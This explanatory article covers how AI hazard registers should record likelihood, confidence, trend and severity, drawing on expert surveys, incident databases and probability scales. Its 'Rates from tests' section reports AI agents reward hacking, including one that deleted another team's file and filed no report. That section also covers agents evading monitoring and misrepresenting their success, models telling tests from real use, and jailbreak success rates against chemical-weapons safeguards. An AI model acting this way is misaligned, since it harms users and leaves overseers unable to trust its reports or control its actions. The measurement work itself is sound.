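# Likelihood, confidence and trend in AI hazard registers

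## What an AI hazard register records, and why one rating is not enough

An AI hazard register is a maintained list of ways artificial intelligence could cause harm, with ratings for each that its keepers revise over time. Companies, government departments and research groups keep such lists, often called "trackers" or "risk registers", mainly to decide which harms deserve money and attention first. The format comes from ordinary risk management, where a register lists an organisation's risks, their order of priority, the owner of each one and the plan for reducing it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines the term in roughly this way. Each row of a register, called an entry, covers one defined harm.

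Many registers give each entry a single rating, such as "high" or "12 out of 25". A reader who sees only that rating cannot tell which of several different things the assessors meant.

### Hazard, incident, risk and severity

Specialists have never agreed on the vocabulary. Soon after its founding, the Society for Risk Analysis set up a committee to define "risk". After four years the committee gave up and advised authors to choose their own definition, as long as they explained it. The risk researcher Stan Kaplan told this story when he accepted an award from the society in 1996, and the textbook chapter *The Words of Risk Analysis* opens with it. A later committee of the Society for Risk Analysis (2018) did produce a glossary, partly by printing seven definitions of risk side by side.

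In that glossary, a hazard is a source of risk whose potential consequences involve harm. A pathogen or a toxic chemical is a hazard whether or not anyone falls ill. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), written for the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, defines the word differently. It defines an AI incident as an event, or series of events, in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads directly or indirectly to harm to health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to an incident, including a near miss.

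Suppose a self-driving car fails to detect a pedestrian, who jumps clear. The OECD would call that event a hazard, while a risk analyst would use the word for the car's unreliable detection, which existed before the event and remains after it. The difference matters because a register's keepers can count events as they occur, but need to rate a lasting source of harm and reassess it periodically. From here on, "hazard" means a source of harm, as in risk science, and "incident" has the OECD's meaning.

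"Risk" also has two meanings. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) contrast two international standards. ISO 31000, written for organisations of every kind, treats risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, so it covers gains as well as losses. ISO/IEC Guide 51, written for safety, ties risk to the probability and severity of harm to people. They prefer the safety definition for advanced AI, and Bengio and colleagues also define risk as the combination of the probability and severity of a harm. That is the sense needed here. Severity is how bad the harm would be if it happened, however likely it is.

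### What the trackers of 2026 can measure

Nobody observes a risk directly. Assessors put entries together from several kinds of tracker, and each kind measures something different.

Catalogues collect the harms that people have thought of. The largest well-known one, MIT's *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024), gathers 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks. It sorts them by cause (a human or an AI, on purpose or not, before or after release) and by seven domains of harm. This helps readers find gaps and notice when two risks share a name. "Privacy", for example, can refer to a model leaking its training data or to freedom from government surveillance. A catalogue doesn't give probabilities, though, and it is a mistake to infer them from it. *The AI Risk Repository* found risks from several AI systems interacting in only 7% of the frameworks, which reflects what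 the frameworks' writers paid attention to and doesn't show that those risks are unlikely.

Incident databases record harms that have happened. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor draws on a news service that processes more than 150,000 articles a day, and language models sort the AI-related events into incidents, hazards and unrelated matters. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* acknowledges that the result is probably only a subset of what occurs. It includes only harms that a news outlet chose to cover, and a company that has paid a fraudster, for example, has reason to keep quiet. The monitor can also count an event twice, because an article that appears more than four days after the event is likely to be entered as a separate one. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* groups the reports into 14 themes and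 tracks each theme's share of coverage, which can fall even as the number of harms in that theme grows.

Model-testing dashboards show what AI systems can do under test. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, published its first *Frontier AI Trends Report* in December 2025, covering more than 30 systems. Such results are useful because they are available before incidents occur. But a test of whether a model can break into a practice network doesn't measure how many criminals will try or how well real targets defend themselves. Tests can also understate risk. Bengio and colleagues warn that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so a dangerous capability may go unnoticed before release. Computer Weekly highlighted their term for the general problem, the "evaluation gap", which means that benchmark results alone do not reliably predict real-world risk.

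When a harm has never occurred, assessors have no incidents to count, so they turn to expert surveys, such as the one MIT researchers ran. The resulting estimates measure what the experts believe, and the experts have no track record on such events that would show how accurate they are.

Finally, there are scientific assessments, in which a large panel reads and weighs everything else. More than 100 experts, including nominees of over 30 countries and international organisations, guided the *International AI Safety Report*, and a United Nations panel released its own preliminary report in July 2026. Of the trackers, these assessments are the best guide to how good the evidence is. However, they are slow, and their panels cannot weigh data that nobody has collected. Bengio and colleagues, for example, found many documented cases of AI-made scams, blackmail and fake intimate images, but little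 systematic data on how common or severe they are.

Some groups now bring these sources together. Michaels, Saeri and Slattery (2026), in *Introducing the AI Risk Navigator*, describe a website that presents MIT's catalogue alongside records of incidents and of laws and policies, leaving readers to draw the connections. They acknowledge that comparisons between the datasets are limited. For instance, each incident is assigned to a single domain, though many span several.

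### Four meanings of "high"

A medium-sized company's register might contain this entry: "Criminals clone an executive's voice and trick staff into sending a payment. Rating: high." The finance director must respond, and the right response depends on which meaning of "high" the assessors intended.

They may have meant that the fraud is probable. If so, she should make it routine for staff to ring back on a known number before releasing any money. Or they may have meant that one successful fraud would be ruinous. Then she should cap the sum any one employee can release and check the insurance, which are both worth doing even if an attack is very unlikely.

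Perhaps they meant that the problem is getting worse, with two attempts last year and nine this year, none successful. That is a reason to buy defences before the company needs them and to reread the entry every month instead of every year. Or "high" may describe the quality of the evidence, because the assessors worked from bank records and police reports. Then she can stop paying for further study and rely on their estimate, whatever it is. The rating might even be reassuring, since good evidence can show that a fraud is rare.

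A director who guesses wrong could spend her budget on call-backs to stop small, frequent scams and leave the company exposed to a single transfer large enough to bankrupt it. OPSS, Britain's product-safety regulator, notes in its risk lexicon that a decision-maker may need to consider whether a risk comes from a high level of hazard or a high likelihood of harm.

Professional assessors mix these meanings too. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), by the World Internet Conference, an international body based in Beijing, contains a table that rates evidence and severity separately for five areas of AI risk, which is better than giving one rating. Yet the severity row for criminal misuse says both that actual harm is substantial and that "incident numbers continue to rise rapidly". A rising number of incidents is a trend, and the number could rise just as rapidly for a crime that cost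 each victim five pounds. The table has no row for trend or likelihood, so the trend was recorded under severity.

A register usually has a separate column for severity. The other three meanings are how probable the harm is, how good the evidence for that estimate is, and whether the risk is rising or falling.

**Likelihood** is the probability that a defined event happens within a stated period. For the company above, it might be the chance that at least one such fraud succeeds in the next twelve months.

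**Confidence** is the strength of the evidence and reasoning behind an estimate. It is not the probability of the event, so assessors can have high confidence that a harm is very unlikely.

**Trend** is the direction and speed of change in a named quantity between two dates. It is separate from how common a harm is, so a rare harm can still be increasing.

Rating confidence separately has precedent in risk science. The Society for Risk Analysis lists several ways to describe a risk, including a triplet, (C′, Q, K). C′ is some specified consequences, Q is a measure of the uncertainty about them (typically a probability), and K is the background knowledge that supports C′ and Q, including a judgement of how strong that knowledge is. Likelihood corresponds to Q and confidence to the judgement within K. Like the other descriptions on the list, the triplet describes a risk at one moment, so identifying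 a trend requires comparing two moments.

### The one-to-five template

The UK government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* (2026), published in September for public-sector teams, uses the most common template in corporate and government offices. A team scores each risk from 1 to 5 for likelihood and from 1 to 5 for impact, the template's word for severity, and multiplies the two scores.

| Score | Likelihood | Impact, if the harm is a financial loss |
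|---|---|---|
| 1 | under 5% | under £10,000 |
| 2 | 5% to 20% | £10,000 to £50,000 |
| 3 | 20% to 50% | £50,000 to £200,000 |
| 4 | 50% to 80% | £200,000 to £1 million |
| 5 | over 80% | over £1 million |

This method lets a team score forty risks in an afternoon with arithmetic everyone can follow, and it produces a ranked list. But it loses information even on the two questions it covers. The 25 possible pairs of scores yield only 14 different products, so very different risks can get the same score. A near-certain loss of a few thousand pounds scores 5 × 1 = 5, and a loss of several million with a chance below 5% scores 1 × 5 = 5. The product roughly approximates expected loss, which the Society for Risk Analysis cautions is informative for large populations and for the risk to an individual but not otherwise. By that standard, it is not informative for a single organisation facing a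 single ruinous event.

The score doesn't record the evidence behind it. If the voice-cloning entry gets 3 for likelihood and 4 for impact, its score is 12 whether the team based the 3 on years of bank records or on a ten-minute discussion in a meeting. The UK government acknowledges that AI projects lack historical data and tells teams to combine several methods, including past records, expert judgement and experiments, but the scoring guidance includes no rating for the quality of the evidence.

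A single rating also leaves out the trend. Rescoring risks over time, as the UK government advises, does not reliably show it either. A likelihood that rises from 21% to 49% scores 3 throughout, so the total stays the same even though the likelihood has more than doubled. When the total does change, say from 8 to 12, the fraud may have become more common, or the team may have found better records of fraud that was just as common before.

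Some assessors respond to thin evidence by raising the likelihood score a point to be safe, say from 2 to 3. The score then reflects both probability and ignorance, and readers cannot separate them, even though a likely hazard calls for prevention and a poorly understood one calls for research. Multiplying likelihood and impact by a third score for confidence would be worse. A poorly evidenced catastrophe with likelihood 3, impact 5 and confidence 1 would score 15, while a well-documented nuisance with likelihood 4, impact 1 and confidence 5 would score 20 and rank above it. A register should therefore record confidence and trend in separate columns and leave them out of the multiplication.

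## Defining the event that a likelihood refers to

Most registers already have a likelihood column, but an entry such as "Voice-cloning fraud: 20%" can't be checked later because it doesn't specify what has to happen, to whom or by when. A checkable entry would give a 20% chance that criminals using a cloned voice will obtain at least £50,000 from this company during 2027, if the company keeps its present payment rules. This wording specifies an event, a severity threshold, a period, a population (here, one company) and the policies in force. Changing any one of these can change the likelihood by a factor of ten or more, even if the hazard stays the same.

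### Per conversation, per company or worldwide

This has legal consequences in the European Union. The AI Act regulates AI systems more strictly the more risk they pose, and it too defines risk as probability combined with severity. Neither the Act nor the guidance on it settles which event the probability refers to. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) illustrates this ambiguity with a weather forecast. A 40% chance of rain can mean that it rained at some point on 40% of similar days. It can also mean a 40% chance of rain at any given minute, which makes rain at some point that day almost certain. Or it can mean that rain will definitely fall on about 40% of the area.

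Likelihoods for AI systems have the same ambiguity. The chance that a single interaction causes harm is usually tiny, but the chance that at least one interaction causes harm during the year grows with the number of users and days. If each interaction independently has probability p of causing harm, the chance of at least one harm in n interactions is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Suppose, for illustration, that a medical chatbot gives dangerously wrong advice in one conversation in a million.

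| Population | Conversations a year | Chance of at least one harm | Expected harms a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One clinic | 20,000 | 2% | 0.02 |
| The vendor's 100 clinics | 2 million | 86% | 2 |
| Users worldwide | 1 billion | practically 100% | 1,000 |

Every row describes the same chatbot, but the clinic's manager should use the top row and a health minister the bottom one. Probability stops being useful in the bottom row, because it is "practically 100%" whether there are 1,000 such harms a year or 10,000. For harms that are bound to happen somewhere, it is better for a register to record the expected number.

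The choice of unit matters more when the person choosing it has something to gain. Under the Act, a provider whose system falls in one of the listed high-risk areas can avoid the stricter rules by judging that the system poses no significant risk. Gasiola and colleagues call this temptation "risk hacking". A provider can quote the per-interaction figure, which is nearly always small. It can also treat a harm it has never recorded as having probability zero, so it benefits from collecting little data. Finding no harms in a small sample is weak evidence. If the true rate were three harms per thousand conversations, about one in twenty samples of 1,000 conversations would contain none, but a million conversations would still produce around 3,000.

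They propose requiring estimates under several interpretations at once, which a register can do with little extra work by giving a per-use figure beside a per-year one. They also read the Act as implying that assessors settle severity before they estimate probability. A register needs the same order, because the event is undefined until someone has said how bad an outcome must be to count.

### The Delphi survey of 24 risks

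The MIT-led expert survey mentioned earlier is the fullest attempt to do this for a whole list of AI harms. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing the group's answers and reasons. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, recruited 272 experts from 37 countries and asked them about the 24 categories of risk in MIT's catalogue. The first round was in September 2025, and two more followed in October and November. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three. Each rated only the risks they said they knew about, so the number of specialists ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency.

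"How likely is harm?" would have been a useless question, since some harm from scams or biased software is already certain. Instead each expert had 100 percentage points to spread over five levels of severity, according to how bad they expected the harm from that risk to be over the next five years. Someone might put 5 points on negligible, 15 on minor, 35 on substantial, 30 on severe and 15 on catastrophic. The last number is that person's probability of catastrophe. The scale had ten columns for different kinds of harm, among them privacy, democratic norms and damage to the environment. Two of them looked like this:

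| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 Negligible | none, or minor injuries | under $10,000 |
| 2 Minor | moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million |
| 3 Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million |
| 4 Severe | up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion |
| 5 Catastrophic | over 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more |

The experts did this twice for each risk. In the "business as usual" scenario, organisations and governments carry on as now and add no further measures specific to AI. In the "pragmatic mitigations" scenario, they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. These are the five risks with the highest average severity under business as usual:

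| Risk | Average severity, 1 to 5 | Chance of catastrophe 2025–2030, business as usual | The same, with pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities (AI with abilities such as deception or weapons design) | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics (developers or states racing each other) | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
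| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | between 5% and 10% |

Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. With mitigations, five stayed above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, power centralisation, environmental harm (12%), and inequality and unemployment (11%). None of the 24 fell below 5%.

The top three risks tie on average severity, yet their chances of catastrophe differ by five percentage points. An average over the whole scale hides differences in the chance of the worst outcomes, which is a good reason for a register to record the probability of passing a stated threshold. Saeri and colleagues also give an interval around each figure, such as 16.9% to 26.4% for dangerous capabilities. The interval reflects how much the average might change with a different sample of experts, not how good their evidence was.

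### What counted as a catastrophe

A pilot version of the survey set the financial threshold for catastrophe at $10 billion. Estimates of existing damage, such as from cybercrime, already exceed that. By that definition, the likelihood of some risks would have been close to 100%, because the catastrophe was already happening every year. Raising the threshold to $100 billion made the likelihood of those risks uncertain again, but it also left some losses without a category. A $50 billion loss, for example, is too large to be severe and too small to be catastrophic.

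The threshold also covers more than a million deaths, a $100 billion loss and "authoritarian lock-in", which few people would call equally bad. Saeri and colleagues concede that authoritarian lock-in may be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million, and that different experts may have pictured different routes to the same level. One expert's 20% could be the chance of a financial crash and another's the chance of an engineered pandemic. Retelling the 21.5% as a one-in-five chance of a million deaths therefore changes the event it refers to.

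The experts' written comments reveal two more gaps. One expert thought that mitigations would struggle to keep the losses from AI discrimination under $20 billion a year. Over five years that is $100 billion, exactly the threshold, but the scale has no rule for whether millions of scattered losses add up to one catastrophe. Another expert asked what the harm should be compared with, and gave the example of a formula that doctors use to estimate kidney function. It overestimates the function of some groups of patients, who then miss out on transplants, and perhaps dozens to hundreds die each year. If the alternative is an expensive blood test that those patients' insurance might not cover, it is unclear how many of the deaths to blame on the formula. An entry can close both gaps by adding, for example, "total losses over the period" and "compared with the same service without AI".

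### The assumed policies

For dangerous capabilities, changing the policy assumption changes the estimate by nearly ten percentage points (21.5% against 12%). Both figures are conditional probabilities, since each assumes that its scenario occurs. A forecast would also need the probability of each scenario. If a register's keepers thought the two scenarios equally likely, and no others possible, they would record about 17%.

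Saeri and colleagues kept the scenario descriptions short because they feared that a specific figure, such as a percentage of GDP spent on safety, would anchor people on a number whose practical meaning was unclear even to specialists. As a result, different experts probably imagined different policies. The survey can't show that the ten-point difference is the benefit of mitigation. The biggest falls came mostly in risks that started high, which had more room to fall. The experts may also have thought these risks easier to reduce, or believed that work on them had already begun, and the survey's design cannot separate these explanations. An organisation can make its own register less ambiguous by naming the policy, for example "if the call-back rule stays in force".

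### Converting a five-year figure

Suppose a company reviews its register every year and wants to include the 21.5%. Dividing by five gives 4.3%, which is slightly wrong, because a catastrophe in the second year requires that none happened in the first. If the rate is constant, the annual probability is 1 − (1 − P)^(1/T), where P is the probability over the whole period and T the number of years:

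1 − (1 − 0.215)^(1/5) ≈ 0.047, or about 4.7% a year.

The error from simple division grows with the probability. For a harm with an 80% chance over five years, dividing by five gives 16% a year, while the formula gives 27.5%.

Converting a likelihood to a different time window can change a hazard's score. On the UK government's one-to-five template, a 21.5% likelihood scores 3 and a 4.7% likelihood scores 1. Two teams with identical beliefs about a hazard would therefore give it different scores, and its rank in the register would depend on which window each team had in mind.

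A constant rate is also a strong assumption for a technology that changes this fast. If the underlying rate instead doubled every year, the same 21.5% total would imply a risk of about 0.8% in the first year and nearly 12% in the fifth. Both patterns give the same five-year figure, so someone deciding what to do next year needs to know which one the experts had in mind.

The time left in a forecast window also shrinks. The survey's period ends in September 2030, so a quarter of it had passed by December 2026. Copying 21.5% into a register now as the risk over "the next five years" would extend the window past its end date. With no catastrophe so far, and assuming a constant rate, the risk over the remaining period is about 17%. A register should therefore record start and end dates, because readers may count "within five years" from the day they read it.

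### Adding the risks together

Eighteen catastrophes, each with a likelihood of 10% or more, seem to make it very likely that at least one will happen by 2030. If the risks were independent and each exactly 10%, the chance of avoiding all of them would be 0.9¹⁸, or about 15%, so the chance of at least one would be about 85%.

Saeri and colleagues warn against this inference. They never asked for the joint probability, and they think the catastrophes are probably correlated. Racing between developers makes it more likely that somebody releases a system with dangerous capabilities, which in turn makes weapons and cyberattacks more likely. Some categories also overlap. For example, an AI that helps somebody make a bioweapon plausibly belongs under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks". The chance of at least one catastrophe would be 10% if a single catastrophe accounted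 for all eighteen entries, and 100% if the catastrophes coincided as rarely as the arithmetic allows. The individual figures are compatible with anything in between, so a total has to be estimated directly, as a separate entry with its own event.

### Experts and forecasters

Participants in forecasting tournaments, including some with long records of accurate predictions, have given far lower estimates. Saeri and colleagues put the tournaments' estimates of AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.01% to 0.35%. The top of that range is about one-sixtieth of 21.5%.

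Part of the gap comes from how a catastrophe was defined. One of the tournaments counted only events that killed at least 800 million people, whereas the survey required a million deaths or a purely financial loss. Saeri and colleagues stress this, and add that their results are within a factor of ten of estimates on forecasting platforms. They cite a Metaculus question about AI causing 1,000 deaths or a $200 billion loss, which is much easier to bring about than 800 million deaths.

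The rest of the gap may come from differences between the two groups of participants. The survey's participants were specialists in AI risk, not forecasters, and some had volunteered. Each rated only their own subjects, which are likely to be the ones that worry them most. Earlier research on long-range forecasting found that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than the best forecasters do. Since the two groups answered different questions, their figures don't show how much of the gap is due to each cause. To find out, one group would have to answer both questions, or both groups would have to answer the same one.

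For now, the survey's numbers are best read as a record of belief, as Saeri and colleagues describe them. They chose the 10% line only as a convenient reference level, and small changes to the severity scale could move individual risks across it, so the "18 of 24" figure could easily change. The ranking is probably more stable, though it depends on the same scale. A register that uses one of these figures should label it as the average belief of specialists in autumn 2025.

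### Rates from tests

Model tests have the reverse problem, because they produce real frequencies of some event other than the harm. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the AI security company Gray Swan in December 2026, is a good source of such figures. It covers 17 benchmarks and 78 model releases, with a short description of what each rate measures.

One benchmark measures reward hacking, which means cheating to complete a task. The published rate is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario in which an agent asked to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, and filed no report. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

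A gap that wide should influence which model a company buys. But 0.8% is a share of runs in scenarios that Gray Swan wrote, and an accounts department has different tasks, temptations and people checking the work. Rates also vary with the definition and setting. The UK's AI Security Institute counts an action as cheating if it reaches the goal by a shortcut that is outside the task's scope or against its rules. In its cyber tests, with 475 runs per model, GPT-5.4 cheated 14.1% of the time and Claude 4.7 Opus 9.1%, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, studied 8,600 sessions of real work with coding agents. About 2% of sessions contained a severe case of an agent evading monitoring, and about 2% contained a severe case of an agent misrepresenting its success. These rates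 are closer to what a company would experience, but they are still rates of misconduct per session, and some misconduct does no damage.

Collections of user reports come closer to actual damage but have no denominator. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* gathers 3,607 unverified reports of misbehaving agents and rates 121 of them severe. The resulting 3.4% is a share of reports, and the number of sessions without a report is unknown, so it can't be used to estimate the chance that the next session ends badly.

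The tracker's figures on chemical and biological weapons show the unit problem again. They give the chance that one attempt to get past a model's safeguards succeeds, which is 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra on chemical weapons. A determined person can try more than once, and if attempts were independent, the probability of at least one success in a hundred would be about 76%. They aren't independent, as data from Gray Swan suggest. In one set of results from its public contests, where people attack models for prizes, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts, of which 2.8% succeeded. That averages well over a thousand attempts each, so if attempts were independent and evenly spread, practically everybody would have got through. Only 1,179 people, or 26%, did. This success rate per attacker can't be worked out from the 2.8% rate per attempt.

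Even the per-attacker figure is only part of the likelihood of harm, because someone who gets past a safeguard still has to obtain the materials and use them.

### Breaking an event into steps

Engineers have a method for joining such pieces together. Probabilistic risk assessment rose to prominence during the Apollo space programme and then spread to nuclear power, where analysts trace the sequences of failures that could end in damage to a reactor's core. They estimate the probability of each step, given that the earlier ones have happened, and multiply. For the voice-cloning fraud, with invented numbers:

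| Step | Probability, given the steps before it |
|---|---|
| Criminals try a cloned voice on the company this year | 40% |
| The call reaches somebody who can release a payment | 50% |
| That person believes it | 25% |
| No later check stops the payment | 40% |

The product is 2%. The separate steps are easier to argue about than a bare 2%, and each can have its own evidence, such as bank warnings for the top row and staged calls to staff for the third. The breakdown also lets readers estimate how much a defence reduces the likelihood. If a call-back rule cuts the last figure from 40% to 4%, the total falls to 0.2%. Gray Swan's break rates can serve as evidence for a single step.

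*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) reworks the method for general-purpose AI. Assessors start from the system's features, such as its abilities, its specialist knowledge and what it can access, and trace causal paths from those to harm in society, recording their evidence and assumptions at each stage. Since no accident records exist for most of these harms, they estimate likelihood and severity in coarse bands, each covering an order of magnitude, and a workbook combines the results into a report card. Bands are more honest than false precision, but multiplying them compounds the uncertainty. If assessors know each of four steps only to within a factor of ten, the product can be uncertain by a factor of ten thousand.

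A deeper difficulty is that the method was developed for machines made of parts. An engineer can diagram a power grid, look up how often each transformer and breaker fails, and combine the rates. Wisakanto and colleagues note that a modern neural network doesn't divide into components like these. Its behaviour also changes with each update, and it may fail in ways the diagram omits. They compare the task to modelling a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running.

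Assuming independence can be misleading here as well. Suppose two AI checkers each miss one fraudulent payment in 100. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss the same payment one time in 10,000. If both run on the same model, a trick that fools one will probably fool the other, and the figure could be close to one in 100. Criminals who learn of the call-back rule may also switch from telephoning to forging an invoice, so a defence that cuts the probability of one path to 0.2% can raise the probability of another.

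The multiplied figure therefore covers only the paths somebody thought of. If the steps are right, the total over the listed paths is a minimum, because any path left out can only add to it. An entry that uses this method should name its paths so that readers can spot any that are missing.

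## Probability scales and their limits

Once assessors have defined an event, they have to express its likelihood, and many organisations have them use a probability word such as "unlikely" or "almost certain". Writers tend to mean different things by these words, so intelligence agencies and scientific bodies publish probability scales, which are tables that tie each word to a range of percentages. The best-known scales work well enough for questions that could plausibly go either way, such as whether a government will fall this year, but they work badly for rare catastrophes because they put very different small probabilities under the same word.

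### How the scales arose

In March 1951 the Board of National Estimates, which wrote joint assessments for the US intelligence agencies, reported that an attack on Yugoslavia that year was "a serious possibility". A few days later the head of the State Department's planning staff asked Sherman Kent, a member of the board, what odds the board had in mind. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This startled the official, who had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed to the wording, and their figures ran from 20% to 80%. Kent recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that this disagreement worried him more than the official's misreading, because the board might have spent months approving sentences without agreeing on what they meant.

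Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, drew up a table that matched phrases to odds. Their first draft started from 11 phrases and attached odds to each. They abandoned it because their evidence couldn't support such fine distinctions and the words wouldn't have conveyed them to readers. The next draft started from the numbers and had five grades. "Probable" meant 75%, give or take about 12 points, and "almost certainly not" meant 7%, give or take about 5. They kept "possible" for events that were neither certain nor impossible but whose odds nobody could estimate. They also banned modifiers such as "serious" before "possible", because these turn it into a vague probability.

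Some of Kent's colleagues laughed at the table and others opposed it. Kent called the opponents "poets" and his own side "mathematicians". One poet accused him of giving language a bogus precision through artificial definitions. Kent conceded that many readers were poets too, and would miss the intended meaning however carefully he chose the word. He gave up on an agreed vocabulary, but a survey printed beside his essay in the same journal, Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, found general agreement on "probable" and much disagreement on other expressions.

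Twelve years later the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) tried percentages instead. Marchio (2014), in *If the Weatherman Can*, traces the idea to senior Pentagon officials who were tired of phrases like "it is believed", and to two generals who ran the agency in the 1970s. The generals reasoned that if weather forecasters could give numbers, so could intelligence analysts. In January 1976 analysts began putting a percentage beside selected judgements, and a letter from A to C for their confidence in the source material.

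The agency then asked 750 readers for their views, and 128 replied. Most of those who replied liked the percentages, but few liked the letters. In July the DIA adopted percentages for all major judgements in one of its main report series and dropped the letters. It kept using the percentages until at least August 1977, and probably for about two years after that.

The experiment faded mainly because its sponsors left. Demand was also weaker than the survey had suggested, which isn't surprising since five in six readers hadn't answered it. In a 1977 study, none of the 97 producers and users of intelligence interviewed mentioned the experiment as an example to follow. Some analysts feared that a percentage made a hunch look like a measurement. Don Mathis, an analyst who wrote these reports, blamed limited training and the agency's failure to track consistently whether its judgements came true.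 Without consistent tracking, the agency lost the main advantage of using numbers, which is that people can check them later.

### Three scales in use

The American and British intelligence communities both eventually assigned official percentages to their words for likelihood. The American scale is in Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203), *Analytic Standards* (2015), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI). The British scale is the probability yardstick of the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA), which the UK government set out in *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025). The UK government traces the yardstick to a scale that military intelligence developed in the early 2000s.

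The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, uses the probability scale in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010).

| ICD 203 (US) | PHIA yardstick (UK) | IPCC |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance: 1–5% | Remote chance: above 0 to about 5% | Exceptionally unlikely: 0–1% |
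| Very unlikely: 5–20% | Highly unlikely: about 10–20% | Very unlikely: 0–10% |
| Unlikely: 20–45% | Unlikely: about 25–35% | Unlikely: 0–33% |
| Roughly even chance: 45–55% | Realistic possibility: about 40% to just under 50% | About as likely as not: 33–66% |
| Likely: 55–80% | Likely or probable: about 55–75% | Likely: 66–100% |
| Very likely: 80–95% | Highly likely: about 80–90% | Very likely: 90–100% |
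| Almost certain: 95–99% | Almost certain: about 95% to just under 100% | Virtually certain: 99–100% |

A 40% chance is "unlikely" on the US intelligence scale, a "realistic possibility" on the UK intelligence scale and "about as likely as not" on the scale used in IPCC climate reports. "Likely" means 55% to 80% on the US scale, 55% to about 75% on the UK scale and 66% to 100% on the IPCC scale. Copying "likely" from sources that use different scales into one column therefore mixes different claims, so a register should name the scale beside each word.

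ICD 203's bands have no gaps between them, so every probability from 1% to 99% has a word. However, a revision from 79% to 81% changes the word from "likely" to "very likely", while a revision from 56% to 79% leaves it at "likely". ODNI also gives each band a synonym, such as "probable" for "likely", and strongly encourages analysts not to mix the two sets of terms in one report.

The British yardstick leaves gaps of about five points between its bands, which keeps neighbouring terms distinct. The gaps cover some 30 of the scale's 100 points, and an assessor whose estimate falls in one has to move it. An estimate of 22%, for example, must be moved to either "highly unlikely" or "unlikely". An even chance also falls in a gap, so the yardstick has no term for it. The gaps do little harm when an analyst is choosing a word for a judgement, but they are more awkward for a register, where a likelihood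 may be calculated and can fall anywhere on the scale.

The IPCC's ranges are nested. "Likely" covers 66% to 100%, so it includes "very likely", which in turn includes "virtually certain". "Likely" is in effect a minimum, so panel members who all accept at least 66% can agree on the word even if they disagree about whether the figure is 75% or 95%. But a reader can't tell which of those figures the panel favoured. Mastrandrea and colleagues reduce this problem by asking for the wording that conveys the most information, so a team that could defend "very likely" shouldn't use "likely".

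Nested ranges cause more trouble at the low end of the scale, where "unlikely" (0–33%) correctly describes both a one-in-three chance and a one-in-a-million chance. The IPCC's guidance note on uncertainty also describes the boundaries as "fuzzy" and warns authors not to use "about as likely as not" to express a lack of knowledge. Hazard registers need the same rule, because "medium" is a tempting default for a hazard that nobody has studied.

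Words on one scale don't convert cleanly into words on another. A British "likely" could mean 60%, which the IPCC calls "about as likely as not", or 70%, which the IPCC also calls "likely". Anyone who has the underlying number can find the right word on any scale. Mastrandrea and colleagues themselves prefer a full probability distribution or a range such as 90–95% when there is enough information for one.

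### One word for 1 in 20 and 1 in 1,000

On the British yardstick, a 5% chance and a 0.1% chance are both a "remote chance", though the first is fifty times the second. A regulator responsible for 1,000 companies, each with the same annual chance of a disaster, would expect 50 disasters a year at 5% and one at 0.1%. The American scale has no term for a 0.1% chance, since its lowest band starts at 1%. The IPCC's scale separates 5% from 0.1%, but its lowest term covers both 1 in 100 and 1 in 100,000.

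A scale this coarse can also conceal the effect of a safety measure. In the earlier voice-cloning example, a call-back rule cut the chance of a successful fraud from 2% to 0.2%, but both figures count as a "remote chance" on the yardstick. The UK government's one-to-five template for AI projects would also score both as 1, because it gives that score to everything under 5%. The forecasters' estimates of AI catastrophe by 2030, from 0.01% to 0.35%, also fit inside a single band, despite a 35-fold spread.

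The scales have this shape partly because intelligence analysts usually compare a few plausible outcomes, and a 1% outcome is seldom one of them. *Assessing Uncertainty in Intelligence* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2012) criticises this habit, citing a prominent textbook that tells analysts to rank hypotheses from most to least credible and then concentrate on those at the top. Major terrorist attacks and the collapse of governments often look unlikely beforehand, but their consequences are large enough that analysts should study them anyway.

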